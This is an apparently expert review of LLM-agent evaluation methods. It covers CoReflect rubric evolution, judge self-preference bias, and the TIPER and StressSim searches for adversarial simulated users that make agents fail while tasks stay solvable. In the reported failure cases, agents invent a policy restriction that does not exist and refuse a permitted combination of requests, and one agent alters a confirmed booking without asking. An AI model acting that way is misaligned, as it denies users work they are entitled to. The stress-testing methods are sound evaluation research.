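| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.67 | 4.63 |
| Qwen3-Next | 4.70 | 4.68 | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.39 | 3.99 |
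| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.60 | 4.46 | 4.29 | 3.75 |

Most of the new spread comes from lower ratings for the lowest-scoring models. The task progress score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, fell by more than half a point. Only the conversations and the scoring changed between rounds, not the model. By round 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score for completing tasks was 22% higher than Haiku's.

### Selecting rubrics by their spread

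The spread was very likely to grow because the procedure selects rubrics that separate the models while keeping their ratings stable. Li and colleagues describe the measures in the first table as "the quantitative feedback criteria used to accept rubric updates", but the paper also reports greater separation and stability as evidence that the procedure works. This is similar to the difficulty filter in task elicitation, which guaranteed a failure rate of 100%. The increase shows that the analyzer can find rubrics and plans that separate the models, which it might have failed to do, but it doesn't show that these differences matter to users. *DecoEvo* identifies a related problem in training, where selecting rubrics by the current model's score can favour rubrics that are easier to satisfy.

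Rank consistency adds little independent support. When models are further apart and their ratings are no noisier, different subsets of conversations will naturally agree more on the order. A rough calculation shows how much. If $s$ is the spread and $e$ is the variance due to noise in a subset's averages, the correlation between subsets is about

$$\rho \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e}.$$

Round 1's values, $s = 0.062$ and $\rho = 0.68$, give $e \approx 0.0018$. With the same noise, the round 3 spread of 0.194 would raise the correlation to about 0.95, compared with the reported 0.92. The calculation treats a rank correlation like an ordinary one, but the wider spread seems enough to explain the whole improvement.

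It is also unclear whether the new plans or the new rubrics produced the results, because both changed between the rounds being compared. Harder plans could expose weaknesses that the old rubric would have caught, and a stricter rubric could lower scores on the old conversations. Li and colleagues found that ratings fell in longer conversations, especially for task completion, and that large and small models were hard to tell apart in short ones. Longer plans could therefore increase the spread of scores even with the same rubric, although each scenario's expected length limits this effect.

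To separate the two effects, the judge would have to do two extra runs, scoring the first-round conversations with the final rubric and the final conversations with the first rubric. The first of these runs needs no new conversations.

### Separation as a measure of test quality

Even so, it is reasonable to want a test to separate models, and the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* no longer do so by much. The remaining questions are how much separation is worth having and what else a test needs.

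Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, measured it for 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. Their score is the spread divided by the average score, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by a meaningful amount. They regard values above 0.4 as good and below 0.2 as minimal. For CoReflect's third round, the spread divided by the average is only about 0.04, and the other factor can't exceed 1, so the score is at most about 0.04. The comparison is harsh on CoReflect because *Benchmark^2* tested models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on questions with right answers, while most of CoReflect's seven models are strong and would be expected to score alike. Even so, CoReflect's spread started very low and remains small after a threefold increase.

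Qian and colleagues also checked whether larger models beat smaller ones from the same family on individual questions. Few benchmarks both showed this order and separated models well. MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge, separated models well, but small models often correctly answered questions that larger models in the same family got wrong. ARC, a set of science questions, showed the expected order but separated models poorly.

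CoReflect's ratings give mixed results on a similar check. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the smaller Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 scores below Sonnet 4, the model it replaced, by 0.10 points in round 1 and 0.20 in round 2. Sonnet 4.5 may be worse at pacing a conversation or guessing what a user wants next, or the revised rubric may penalise something harmless in its style. The spread would rise in either case, so someone would have to read the conversations to tell which is right.

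Stable rankings also don't show that a rubric measures the intended quality. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety and privacy tests, lists three requirements for a good benchmark: its items measure the intended quality, it distinguishes between models, and it produces consistent rankings when regenerated. CoReflect's internal measures cover only the last two. A rubric that gave points for long replies could separate models widely and rank them the same way every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that two judges gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs but were strongly biased by the order in which they saw the answers.

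### A Gemini judge and Gemini targets

The choice of judge raises another doubt about the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Pro also analysed the results and proposed the new criteria. Pro finished first in all three rounds and was the only model whose overall rating rose in round 2. It improved on all six criteria.

The self-preference that Xu and colleagues found in machine translation also affects judges that use rubrics. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges and found the bias even on criteria that a program could check. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to wrongly pass its own answers than those of unrelated models, Google's open Gemma models were 3% to 16% more likely, and Llama 4 Maverick was less likely. Gemini was not tested. Criteria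 about communication were among the most susceptible, which is a concern for CoReflect because half of its rubric is about style and personalisation.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model wrote an answer, an easy precaution, removed only about 8% of the bias in medical judging. The judges seem to favor answers that resemble their own, regardless of which model wrote them.

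However, self-preference doesn't explain the growth in spread. When recalculated from the published ratings without the two Gemini models, the spread still more than doubles, from 0.054 in round 1 to 0.116 in round 2. The bias could have inflated Pro's lead over the best non-Gemini model, which grew from 0.07 to 0.14 points.

More conversations would not fix a bias of this sort. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments from nine judges and divided the variation in scores into parts. For $n_i$ test items and $n_j$ judges, the error when comparing models includes

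$$\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}.$$

The first term comes from models doing better on some items than others, and it shrinks as the tester adds items. The second comes from judges' leanings towards particular models, and only more judges can reduce it. If each of CoReflect's models had a conversation for all 953 pairs, the sampling error of a model's average, calculated from the variance within a model, would be about 0.012 points. This small error does not include the judge's leanings.

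With one judge and unlimited items, the smallest gap Anand could reliably detect was between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark. CoReflect's best and worst models were 0.39 points apart in round 2. Anand's numbers don't carry over directly, because his panel included a deliberately weak judge and his rubric asked for a single overall score, but they are a good reason not to trust differences of a tenth of a point. A second judge from another company would have been a cheap improvement. On three of Anand's four benchmarks, two judges with 30 items were more reliable than one judge with unlimited items.

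### What the human ratings support

Three graduate students also rated CoReflect conversations. Between rounds 1 and 3, the average difference between their ratings and the judge's fell from 0.70 to 0.51 points. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.44 to 0.59. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

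These are the paper's best results because people outside the loop supplied the ratings. The two measures also support each other. Kappa can rise simply because scores become more varied, but greater variety would tend to increase the average difference, which fell. The longer rubric added little burden, increasing the amount of text raters had to read by less than 10%.

But the students and the judge both used the new rubric in each round. Their agreement shows that the revised criteria are clearer, in the sense that a person and a language model using them reach more similar scores. This is useful, since vague criteria were part of the problem that Li and colleagues set out to solve. It doesn't show that the criteria are closer to what users care about. The students and the judge would also agree closely if the rubric covered only whether a reply contained a table. The two measures also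 compare ratings of conversations, not rankings of models, so they can't rule out that the judge favours Gemini.

A fairer test would measure the old and new rubrics against a fixed standard. *SkillCoach* (2026) does this for rubrics that assess how agents use skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. It compares the first and final rubrics against the same human-written list of key points, on 50 test cases from task groups not used in the revision. A judge model that had written neither rubric found that the first covered 72% of those points and the final one 84%. Automatic revision can therefore improve a rubric by an outside standard, which makes CoReflect's claim more plausible but does not test it.

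*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a standard during the revision itself. The system, developed at Alibaba's mapping company Amap, scores how human-like a chatbot's replies are and, like CoReflect, revises its rubric and test cases together. Three experts first rated 200 replies and agreed on every score. The system revises the rubric until its judge agrees with the experts often enough, and each change must also help on cases other than the one that prompted it. Final agreement was 86%. The experts then rated replies to 178 new cases that had not been used in the revision.

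The new ratings also show that this standard is hard to obtain, since the experts agreed unanimously on only 51% of the 712 new replies. The rubric was therefore based on the clear cases, and much of the task is unclear. *GrowLoop* also accepts a set of test cases only if it ranks four models in the order that other benchmarks suggest. This guards against test cases that separate models in meaningless ways, which CoReflect's measures allow, but it would also reject a set that correctly showed a highly rated model to be worse at conversation.

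## TIPER: evolving a difficult user while keeping the task solvable

CoReflect had no correct answers to check its scores against. Customer-service benchmarks like τ-bench have them, but a database check can't show why a target failed. A simulated customer who insists on the wrong refund method, or hangs up before the booking goes through, leads to the same score of zero as a careless target. A search that rewards failure will probably find such customers unless it is designed to avoid them.

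He, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, extended τ-bench with users who are impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. They produced these traits by changing the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that played the user, rather than relying on a prompt. For impatience, for example, they took four pairs of replies that differed only in that trait and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity. Adding a scaled copy of that difference while the model wrote made it more impatient. On the resulting benchmark, *τ-Trait*, agents' performance fell by 4% to 20% on average, which He and colleagues attribute to the agents' lack of robustness.

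The users probably caused some of this. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 872 τ-Trait conversations. In 244 (28%), the simulated user made a task-critical error, meaning one that prevents the target from completing the task. Most often the user contradicted a requirement, as when a customer with two items to exchange says that the lamp is the only one. The rate was 25% for confused users and 31% for sceptical ones. Barres and colleagues found a rate of 12% to 13% for ordinary simulated users in the shop and airline tasks, but their users ran on GPT-4.1, a larger model, so the traits may not explain the whole difference.

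TIPER (task-integrity-preserving persona evolution) is a search for difficult users, designed to keep such errors rare. Xie and colleagues developed it at the University of California, Santa Barbara and the company Cresta.

### The objective

TIPER looks for one persona per domain, such as a single kind of customer for every telecom task. The persona describes how the user communicates and can't contain task-specific details such as account numbers or dates. Each task's goal and facts still come from the benchmark.

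Let $J_i(p)$ be the target's average score on task $i$ with persona $p$, counting only valid conversations. Let $p_0$ be the benchmark's ordinary user and $\rho(p)$ the share of conversations that are valid, averaged over the $N$ tasks. The objective is

$$\max_p \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i(p_0) - J_i(p)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(p) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

TIPER searches for the persona that causes the largest average fall in the target's score, provided that no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of its conversations are invalid. The average includes only valid conversations, so breaking a task does not count in a persona's favor. The limit $\varepsilon$ rules out a persona that breaks nine conversations in ten and leaves only a few unusual ones to measure.

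The search itself uses a rougher version. It scores every completed conversation, valid or not, and then checks only the failures for validity. It rejects a persona if more than 5% of its failures contain a task-critical error. Most personas that reach this check have had 60 conversations, and if fewer than 20 of those failed, a single invalid failure is enough for rejection. Xie and colleagues made the check strict on purpose but concede that the error rate is a noisy estimate when few conversations fail.

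### One generation of the search

The search adapts a method for improving prompts from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025), in which a language model reads records of a system's successes and failures and rewrites the system's prompt in response. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered the score while still containing everything needed for the task. The reversed search added trivia about honey and the Nile to the instructions for a mathematics competition, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

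With TIPER's usual settings, one generation runs as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the active set, which starts with the ordinary user and can hold three personas. Personas that are the hardest on more tasks have a higher chance of selection.
2. The target talks with the parent on ten tasks, twice each.
3. GPT-5.5 reads the conversations, paying particular attention to how the target overcame the persona's resistance. On the customer-service tasks, it proposes three weaknesses to exploit, chooses one, and rewrites about half of the persona to exploit it.
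4. A smaller model checks the new text, the child. It rejects personas that sound unnatural, tell the user to invent facts or refuse direct questions, or mention details of one task. A separate filter rejects near copies of earlier proposals.
5. The target talks with the child on the same ten tasks. The child goes forward only if the target scores lower than it did with the parent.
6. The child then plays the user on a separate set of ranking tasks, twice each. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, read the failures and apply the 5% limit.
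7. A task-by-task comparison decides whether the child joins the active set and which personas it replaces.

If the child fails at step 4, 5 or 6, GPT-5.5 receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times in all. The search runs for 15 generations.

Under GPT-5.5's instructions, conversations that time out or reach the 100-step limit also don't count as failures, so the persona has to lead the target into a wrong action. Shim and colleagues' hand-written users, by contrast, may have lowered scores partly by using up steps.

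### Keeping personas that are hard in different ways

Suppose the shop has two ranking tasks, and the target has two conversations per task with each of three personas. The table shows the target's success rates.

| Persona | Exchange two items | Change an address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Persona A is harder than C on the exchange and equally hard on the address, so A *dominates* C and the search drops C. Persona B stays because it is the only one that ever makes the target fail on the address. The averages don't distinguish B from C, and a search that always developed the hardest persona would work only on A. If a mutation of B then scores 0.5 and 0, its average of 0.25 makes it the hardest persona so far, even though B's own average was poor. The mutation replaces B, while A stays because no other persona makes the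 target fail every exchange.

This is *Pareto selection*, which keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with two alternatives for improving prompts, using a small Qwen model on four kinds of task. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the four prompts with the highest average scores.

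TIPER may not get the same benefit. One persona will rarely be at least as hard as another on all 30 ranking tasks, so nearly every candidate could survive the comparison. TIPER then keeps the three with the lowest average scores, which is close to the rule that did worst in the prompt experiment. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that many candidates may survive but didn't test TIPER with a different selection rule. The search ends by choosing the persona with the lowest average score, so the final results leave out any others that expose different failures.

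### Results on unseen tasks

Each domain's tasks fall into three sets that don't overlap. Telecom has 30 search tasks for writing personas, 30 ranking tasks for choosing among them, and 54 test tasks for the final measurement. The test set is necessary because the persona ranked hardest out of many usually owes part of its score to luck on the ranking tasks, so it looks harder than it is. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that GEPA and similar methods assume their selection scores are informative about unseen examples, an assumption the test tasks check.

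The first experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as both the target and the simulated user. They covered τ³-Bench and three other benchmarks: *Lost-in-Conversation*, where the user reveals instructions bit by bit; *ColBench*, where the target questions a user and then writes code; and *VitaBench*, which covers everyday services such as deliveries and travel bookings. The target attempted each test task three times, and the scores exclude invalid conversations. The table gives average scores in per cent and the drops in percentage points.

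| Domain | Benchmark | Ordinary user | TIPER persona | Fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | τ³-Bench | 81.5 | 56.2 | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Banking | τ³-Bench | 33.3 | 27.5 | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |
| Retail | τ³-Bench | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Airline | τ³-Bench | 86.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Maths | Lost-in-Conversation | 89.9 | 56.2 | 33.7 | 21.1 to 46.1 |
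| Database | Lost-in-Conversation | 65.2 | 50.4 | 14.8 | 4.3 to 25.5 |
| Actions | Lost-in-Conversation | 52.6 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 to 20.7 |
| Coding | ColBench | 44.6 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 7.0 to 28.6 |
| Delivery | VitaBench | 66.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
| In-store | VitaBench | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 to 20.8 |
| Travel booking | VitaBench | 51.7 | 34.2 | 17.5 | 6.7 to 28.3 |
| Cross-domain | VitaBench | 54.2 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 6.7 to 32.5 |

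The score fell in all 12 settings, by a median of 16.1 points. For banking, retail and airline the interval includes zero, and for in-store services it touches zero, so none of these four results is convincing alone. But 12 falls out of 12 would be very unlikely if the personas were no harder than the ordinary user. The intervals account for the limited number of test tasks, but not for how much the result would change if another search found a different persona.

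Reliability fell further in some domains. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved on all three attempts fell from 70.4% to 35.2% in telecom and from 79.1% to 25.0% in maths. Xie and colleagues call this share pass^3, as τ-bench does, but they define pass^k as at least $k$ successes in three attempts. Their pass^1 therefore equals pass@3 in τ-bench's formulas.

They then repeated the whole search for six other models in telecom, maths, coding and delivery. With GPT-5.4 included, this gave 28 pairs of model and domain. The average score fell in every pair, by a median of 22.9 points. Eight of the 28 intervals include zero, five of them in maths. Telecom gave the most consistent results, with falls of 13.0 to 39.5 points and no interval that includes zero. These results can't be used to rank the models by robustness, because each model faced a persona written for it. GLM-5.2 lost only 0.8 points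 in maths, which may mean it copes well with difficult users or that the search didn't find an effective persona.

Fixed difficult users lowered scores much less than TIPER did. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash with Shim and colleagues' four hand-written users and with an adapted version of PPol, a method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) that evolves personas. TIPER lowered scores the most in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 15 points more than the strongest alternative, with a median of 7.5. The hand-written users sometimes raised the score. V4-Flash scored 10 points higher on airline tasks when customers also asked for unavailable services, though with 50 test tasks that could be chance.

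TIPER could adapt to each target, which gave it an advantage over the hand-written users. The adapted PPol could also adapt to each target, because it had the same objective and search budget as TIPER. But it generated a separate persona for each test task, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the search method.

A search is also fairly expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 12 GPT-5.4 settings cost $1,500 to $2,500 in total, including the final tests, or roughly $125 to $210 each. Komoravolu and Mrini estimate that a run of Agent-Testing Agent costs about $3.

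### Were the tasks still solvable?

Whether the falls reveal weaknesses in the targets depends on how well the two judges removed invalid conversations. For the customer-service tasks, the judges' instructions favour accepting conversations. They call a false alarm "far more damaging than a miss" and tell the judges to accept doubtful cases. They also allow the customer to forget part of the task and never mention it, as long as the customer doesn't contradict it. A target might discover the missing part by asking whether there is anything else, but it can't act on a request the customer never makes. The judges may therefore accept conversations in which even a competent target couldn't have succeeded.

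A human audit removes much of this worry. Two annotators read 150 failures that the judges had accepted, 30 each from telecom, banking, maths, coding and delivery, without seeing the judges' verdicts. A failure counted as valid if the user kept to the goal and the facts and did not obstruct access to essential information. The annotators agreed on 145 cases, and a third person decided the other five. Of the 150 failures, 148 were valid, one was invalid and one remained uncertain.

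For each valid failure, the annotators also tried to identify the turn where the agent made its mistake, the rule it broke and a better action available at that point. They succeeded in 143 cases. This is much stronger evidence that the target was at fault than Agent-Testing Agent or CoReflect provides. It doesn't show that the persona caused each mistake, since GPT-5.4 fails two thirds of its banking attempts even with an ordinary user.

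One ColBench conversation shows how difficult a user can be and still count as valid. The task is to write a function that describes the weather from temperature and wind speed. The simulated user knows the exact cutoffs but follows a persona that answers only the first part of a multi-part question. The agent asks about the temperature units, whether the user has specific cutoffs in mind, and what kind of phrase to return. The user doesn't know the units and just wants "a simple phrase, that kind of thing". The agent invents its own cutoffs, and the code fails the hidden tests.

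Xie and colleagues argue, correctly, that the agent could have recovered the cutoffs with a more focused question, and a careful programmer would probably have asked again. But the agent had already asked once, and many people would take the reply to mean that the user had no cutoffs in mind. The ordinary user gave the cutoffs in response to much the same question. So the task was still solvable, but the agent had to be more persistent.

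In telecom, removing the validity checks made the search less effective, even though the checks forbid some ways of causing failure. The table shows the fall in average score on the test tasks, in points.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Without the 5% limit on invalid failures | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Without the check of the persona's text | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from shortcuts that don't work on new tasks. For example, a persona that mentions a particular order may be difficult on one search task and useless elsewhere. The final scoring also contributes to this result because it excludes invalid conversations, so failures that a persona caused by breaking tasks don't count in the test.

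Another experiment makes it less likely that these differences came from luck in a single search. When each of three models wrote the personas in separate runs, the full method found telecom personas that lowered GPT-5.4's score by 23.5, 25.3 and 29.6 points, all much larger drops than those found without the checks. The search was less dependable in delivery, where personas from two of the models lowered the score by 25.0 and 24.2 points, but those from GLM-5.2 lowered it by only 7.5.

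### Giving the same persona to another model

The most serious limit on these results concerns the model that plays the user. Xie and colleagues took the personas that TIPER had found with GPT-5.4 as the user and had V4-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 play them, with the wording unchanged. GPT-5.4 remained the target. The table shows how many points its scores fell compared with its scores for an ordinary user played by the same model.

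| Model playing the user | Telecom, average | Telecom, all three succeed | Delivery, average | Delivery, all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| V4-Flash | 4.3 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 17.5 |

The target still did worse in every case, but in telecom the drop in its average score shrank by more than four fifths. More of the effect remained in delivery, where the target failed fewer attempts overall but still lost nearly as many of the tasks it would otherwise have solved in all three attempts.

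The difficulty therefore depends on both the persona and the model playing it. V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 may play the same customer more cooperatively, for instance by volunteering facts that GPT-5.4 holds back. The search may also have found wording that produces awkward behaviour in GPT-5.4 but has little effect on other models. Xie and colleagues didn't measure how faithfully each model followed the persona, so their data can't separate these explanations. GPT-5.4 playing both sides is probably not the main cause, because telecom scores fell just as clearly when it played the user for six other targets.

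Scores with ordinary simulated users can be much less sensitive to this choice. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a tool-use benchmark in which the agent may need to ask the user for help, GPT-5.5's score on one measure varied by a standard deviation of only 2.2 points when the user's model was changed. The benchmark differs from telecom support in many ways, but one would expect a greater effect on TIPER because a TIPER persona, unlike an ordinary simulated user, is kept because it worked with one particular simulator.

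So the 25.3-point drop shows that GPT-5.4 has weaknesses in telecom support that the ordinary simulated user mostly doesn't expose, but it is a poor estimate of how much worse the model would do with customers who fit the persona's description. A tester could require each new persona to lower the score with two different models playing the user, though this would take more conversations. That check would not test whether the simulated user resembles people, which Xie and colleagues assess with a measure called the User-Sim Index.

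### What the difficult users do

To study the failures that the personas exposed, Xie and colleagues collected 139 pairs of conversations with GPT-5.4 from τ³-Bench and VitaBench. In each pair, the target succeeded with the ordinary user and failed the same task with the TIPER persona. Two judges independently labelled the user's behaviour and the target's mistake, and the results include only the labels they agreed on.

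The behaviours are mostly ordinary. Users give too little information, mention requests one at a time, insist on one small step before the next, refer to things vaguely, bundle several actions together, or let the agent's wrong assumptions stand. In τ³-Bench, giving too little information was the most common of these six behaviours, at 28% of the labels, followed by mentioning requests one at a time at 22% and insisting on small steps at 21%. In VitaBench, mentioning requests one at a time accounted for 55% of the labels. The airline customer who mentions a second passenger late would fit that behaviour.

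The target's mistakes fall into six groups, with a seventh for everything else.

| Failure | What the target does |
|---|---|
| Trusting unverified reports | Accepts the user's description of a device or account without checking it with a tool |
| Committing too early | Takes an irreversible step for one item before asking about the others |
| Inventing a restriction | Refuses a combination of requests that the policy allows |
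| Abandoning a conditional request | Gives up on "do this if..." without checking the condition |
| Assuming a tool is missing | Drops part of the task although it has the tool to do it |
| Considering too few options | Takes the first workable option without listing the rest |

When users gave little information or left wrong assumptions uncorrected, the target often trusted unverified reports. When they made requests one at a time, it often considered too few options or wrongly assumed a tool was missing. But most behaviours were linked to several kinds of failure, and Xie and colleagues present these links as associations. Some pairs in which the target succeeded with the ordinary user and failed with the persona would also arise even if the persona had no effect. If a target solved a task half the time with either user, a quarter of all pairs would fit this pattern.

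A retail case from the paper's appendix shows one of these failures. A customer wants a laptop order sent to her New York address, the laptop in it swapped for another model, and a watch in a separate order swapped for one with a black dial. With the ordinary user, the target makes all three changes. The TIPER persona is a customer who thinks about one item or action at a time. She mentions the laptop first, then the watch, and then the address, but the target has all three requests before it changes anything. It summarises them and she agrees. It then tells her to choose between changing the address and changing the laptop, because a pending order allows only one change. The policy has no such rule. The target wrongly applied a limit on changing items to the address as well.

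The target is clearly at fault for that failure, but the persona's instructions allow the customer to be more misleading than she was in this conversation. If the agent warns that it can act only once, she is supposed to say something like "this is the only item I am changing in this part". The judges' instructions give almost the same statement, without "in this part", as an example of a violation when the customer has a second item to exchange. The task remains solvable because the persona tells her to list everything if the agent asks about the whole order. But her answer could easily mislead an agent that asked a sensible question, and the human audit covered five domains that did not include retail.

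## StressSim: searching for the hardest valid user for each task

TIPER searches for one persona that makes a target fail across a whole domain. That persona is a compromise, because a habit that causes trouble in one task may be harmless in another. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces StressSim, which runs a new search for each task. StressSim keeps the user's goal and facts fixed and changes only the instructions for how the user pursues that goal from turn to turn.

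### Three modules and one turn

Simulated users often lose track of a long goal. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, classified such failures in about 50 conversations where small open models played the user. A third were confusions, such as returning an item the user was meant to exchange. Another 23% contradicted the user's facts or constraints, and 21% involved ending the conversation too early or not at all. Their method splits the goal into parts and has a language model update the status of each part after every turn. Showing this record to the simulated user before each reply raised its average success on those parts by up to 5.4%, and further training increased the gain to up to 14.1 points.

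StressSim uses a similar record in the first of its three modules, which run on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model:

- The *goal tracker* turns the goal into a list of objectives, such as booking a train. After each turn it marks every objective as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
- The *turn planner* reads the goal, the persona, the conversation and the tracker's list. It sets the style of the next message, the information to include, any errors to make, and whether to end the conversation.
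- The *utterance writer* turns that plan into a message. It can't see the conversation or the goal.

The search rewrites only the turn planner's instructions. StressSim's tracker covers only objectives, whereas Mehri and colleagues also tracked preferences and rules of behaviour. A separate validity check therefore has to catch a simulated user who contradicts a preference.

In one published MultiWOZ conversation, for example, the user has just booked a restaurant table for six people at noon on Sunday and still needs a train to London on Monday after 16:45. The tracker should now list the restaurant as completed and the train as not attempted. The planner's instructions describe a rushed, mildly annoyed customer who asks for exactly one missing piece of information at a time, so a suitable plan would ask for a departure time and mention Monday and 16:45. The writer produces "What time after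 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?"

The message doesn't mention a train. The target, also GPT-5.4 nano, takes it as a request about the restaurant and moves the table to Monday at 17:00. It should have asked before changing a confirmed booking, although a human clerk might have misunderstood the message too. The user's reaction is harder to believe. When told that the table has moved, the user just asks for the train's departure time. A real customer would probably object, which would give the target a chance to fix the mistake.

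### The validity test and the score

A language model checks which pieces of required information the user has given. A piece counts only if the user mentioned it before the target did, or explicitly accepted it. A second check covers five conditions on the user's behaviour:

- *Natural*: the user sounds like a plausible customer, not someone testing a system.
- *Self-consistent*: the user doesn't contradict earlier constraints, goals or booking intentions.
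- *Progressive*: the user doesn't deliberately block progress after reasonable clarification.
- *Non-repetitive*: the user doesn't keep repeating a request, correction or complaint.
- *Goal-seeking*: the user is still trying to complete the assigned task.

A conversation is valid if the user gives all the required information and meets all five conditions. Frustration, caution and confusion are allowed.

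The search then scores each conversation. Let $r$ be the target's task reward, from 0 for failure to 1 for full success, and let $v$ be 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. Up to a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r) - \beta(1 - v), \qquad \beta = 5.$$

Suppose an airline customer gives all the necessary facts, though in an awkward order, and the target books the wrong flight. The score is (1 − 0) − 0 = 1. If the customer never mentions the date and the target fails, the score is (1 − 0) − 5 = −4. A valid conversation in which the target succeeds scores 0, so it ranks above the invalid failure.

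Any $\beta$ above 1 ranks every valid conversation above every invalid one, so $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 10$ give the same ranking. Yet with Kimi K2.6 as the target on MultiWOZ, pass^4 was 0.340 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.420 at $\beta = 10$. The difference must come from chance or from the model that rewrites the planner's instructions, because that model receives the score. Sharma and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a small trade-off between difficulty and validity.

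### A search with 20 conversations

The search for one task runs as follows:

1. A language model writes several variants of a starting set of planner instructions.
2. The target has one conversation with a user following each variant, and the program scores it.
3. The program picks the highest-scoring variants with valid conversations as parents.
4. A language model reads each parent's instructions, score and conversation, and writes new versions meant to make the user harder while keeping the conversation valid. The program removes duplicates.
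5. The target has one conversation with each new version. The best of the old and new versions survive, and the cycle repeats.

StressSim is limited to 20 conversations per task and selects the highest-scoring instructions. It compares candidates using a single conversation each, whereas GEPA, the method TIPER adapts, compares them on many tasks.

One conversation is weak evidence that a user is difficult. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 41% of its retail conversations with the standard user. If the new instructions had no effect, about 8 of 20 conversations would still fail on average, and StressSim could select a user because of one unlucky run. StressSim also uses finer signals of how much of the task the target completed, which may break some ties between failed conversations. Rerunning the leading candidates before choosing one would be more reliable and might also find harder users.

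For Gemini on retail tasks, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 conversations lowered pass^4 from 0.168 to 0.100. Doubling it again to 40 did not lower pass^4 further, but pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568, so the target failed all four attempts more often.

### Results against standard and hand-written users

Sharma and colleagues compared StressSim with standard simulated users and with the four simulated users that Shim and colleagues wrote by hand. The table gives pass^4 for some settings.

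| Tasks | Target | Standard user | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.532 | 0.168 |
| τ-bench retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.296 | 0.112 |
| τ-bench airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.244 | 0.076 |
| τ-bench airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.200 | 0.072 |

On retail tasks, StressSim lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano and Kimi to zero, and scores with StressSim were lower than with any hand-written user. GPT-5.4 nano already scored zero on airline tasks with the standard user, so the search could not lower its score further.

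Sharma and colleagues' headline result is that Gemini's pass^4 on retail tasks fell by 69%. Its success rate on a single attempt fell by 35%, from 0.588 to 0.384, and its pass@4 fell by only 15%. Pass^4 amplifies moderate changes in the success rate. If every task had the same success rate, a 35% fall in that rate would lower pass^4 by about 82%. Gemini became less reliable with these users, but it could still complete most of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

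On MultiWOZ, Shim and colleagues' hand-written user, who asks for unavailable services, lowered pass^4 more than StressSim did for all three targets. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to poorer goal preservation, since for two targets the hand-written user conveyed all the required information at the first attempt in only 80% and 84% of cases. But with Gemini the figure was 98%, and that user still lowered success more than StressSim did. A better explanation may be that the hand-written user adds three impossible requests to the goal, which StressSim's rules forbid. The rules therefore exclude a difficulty that real customers can cause, even though an agent should be able to decline such requests and finish the rest.

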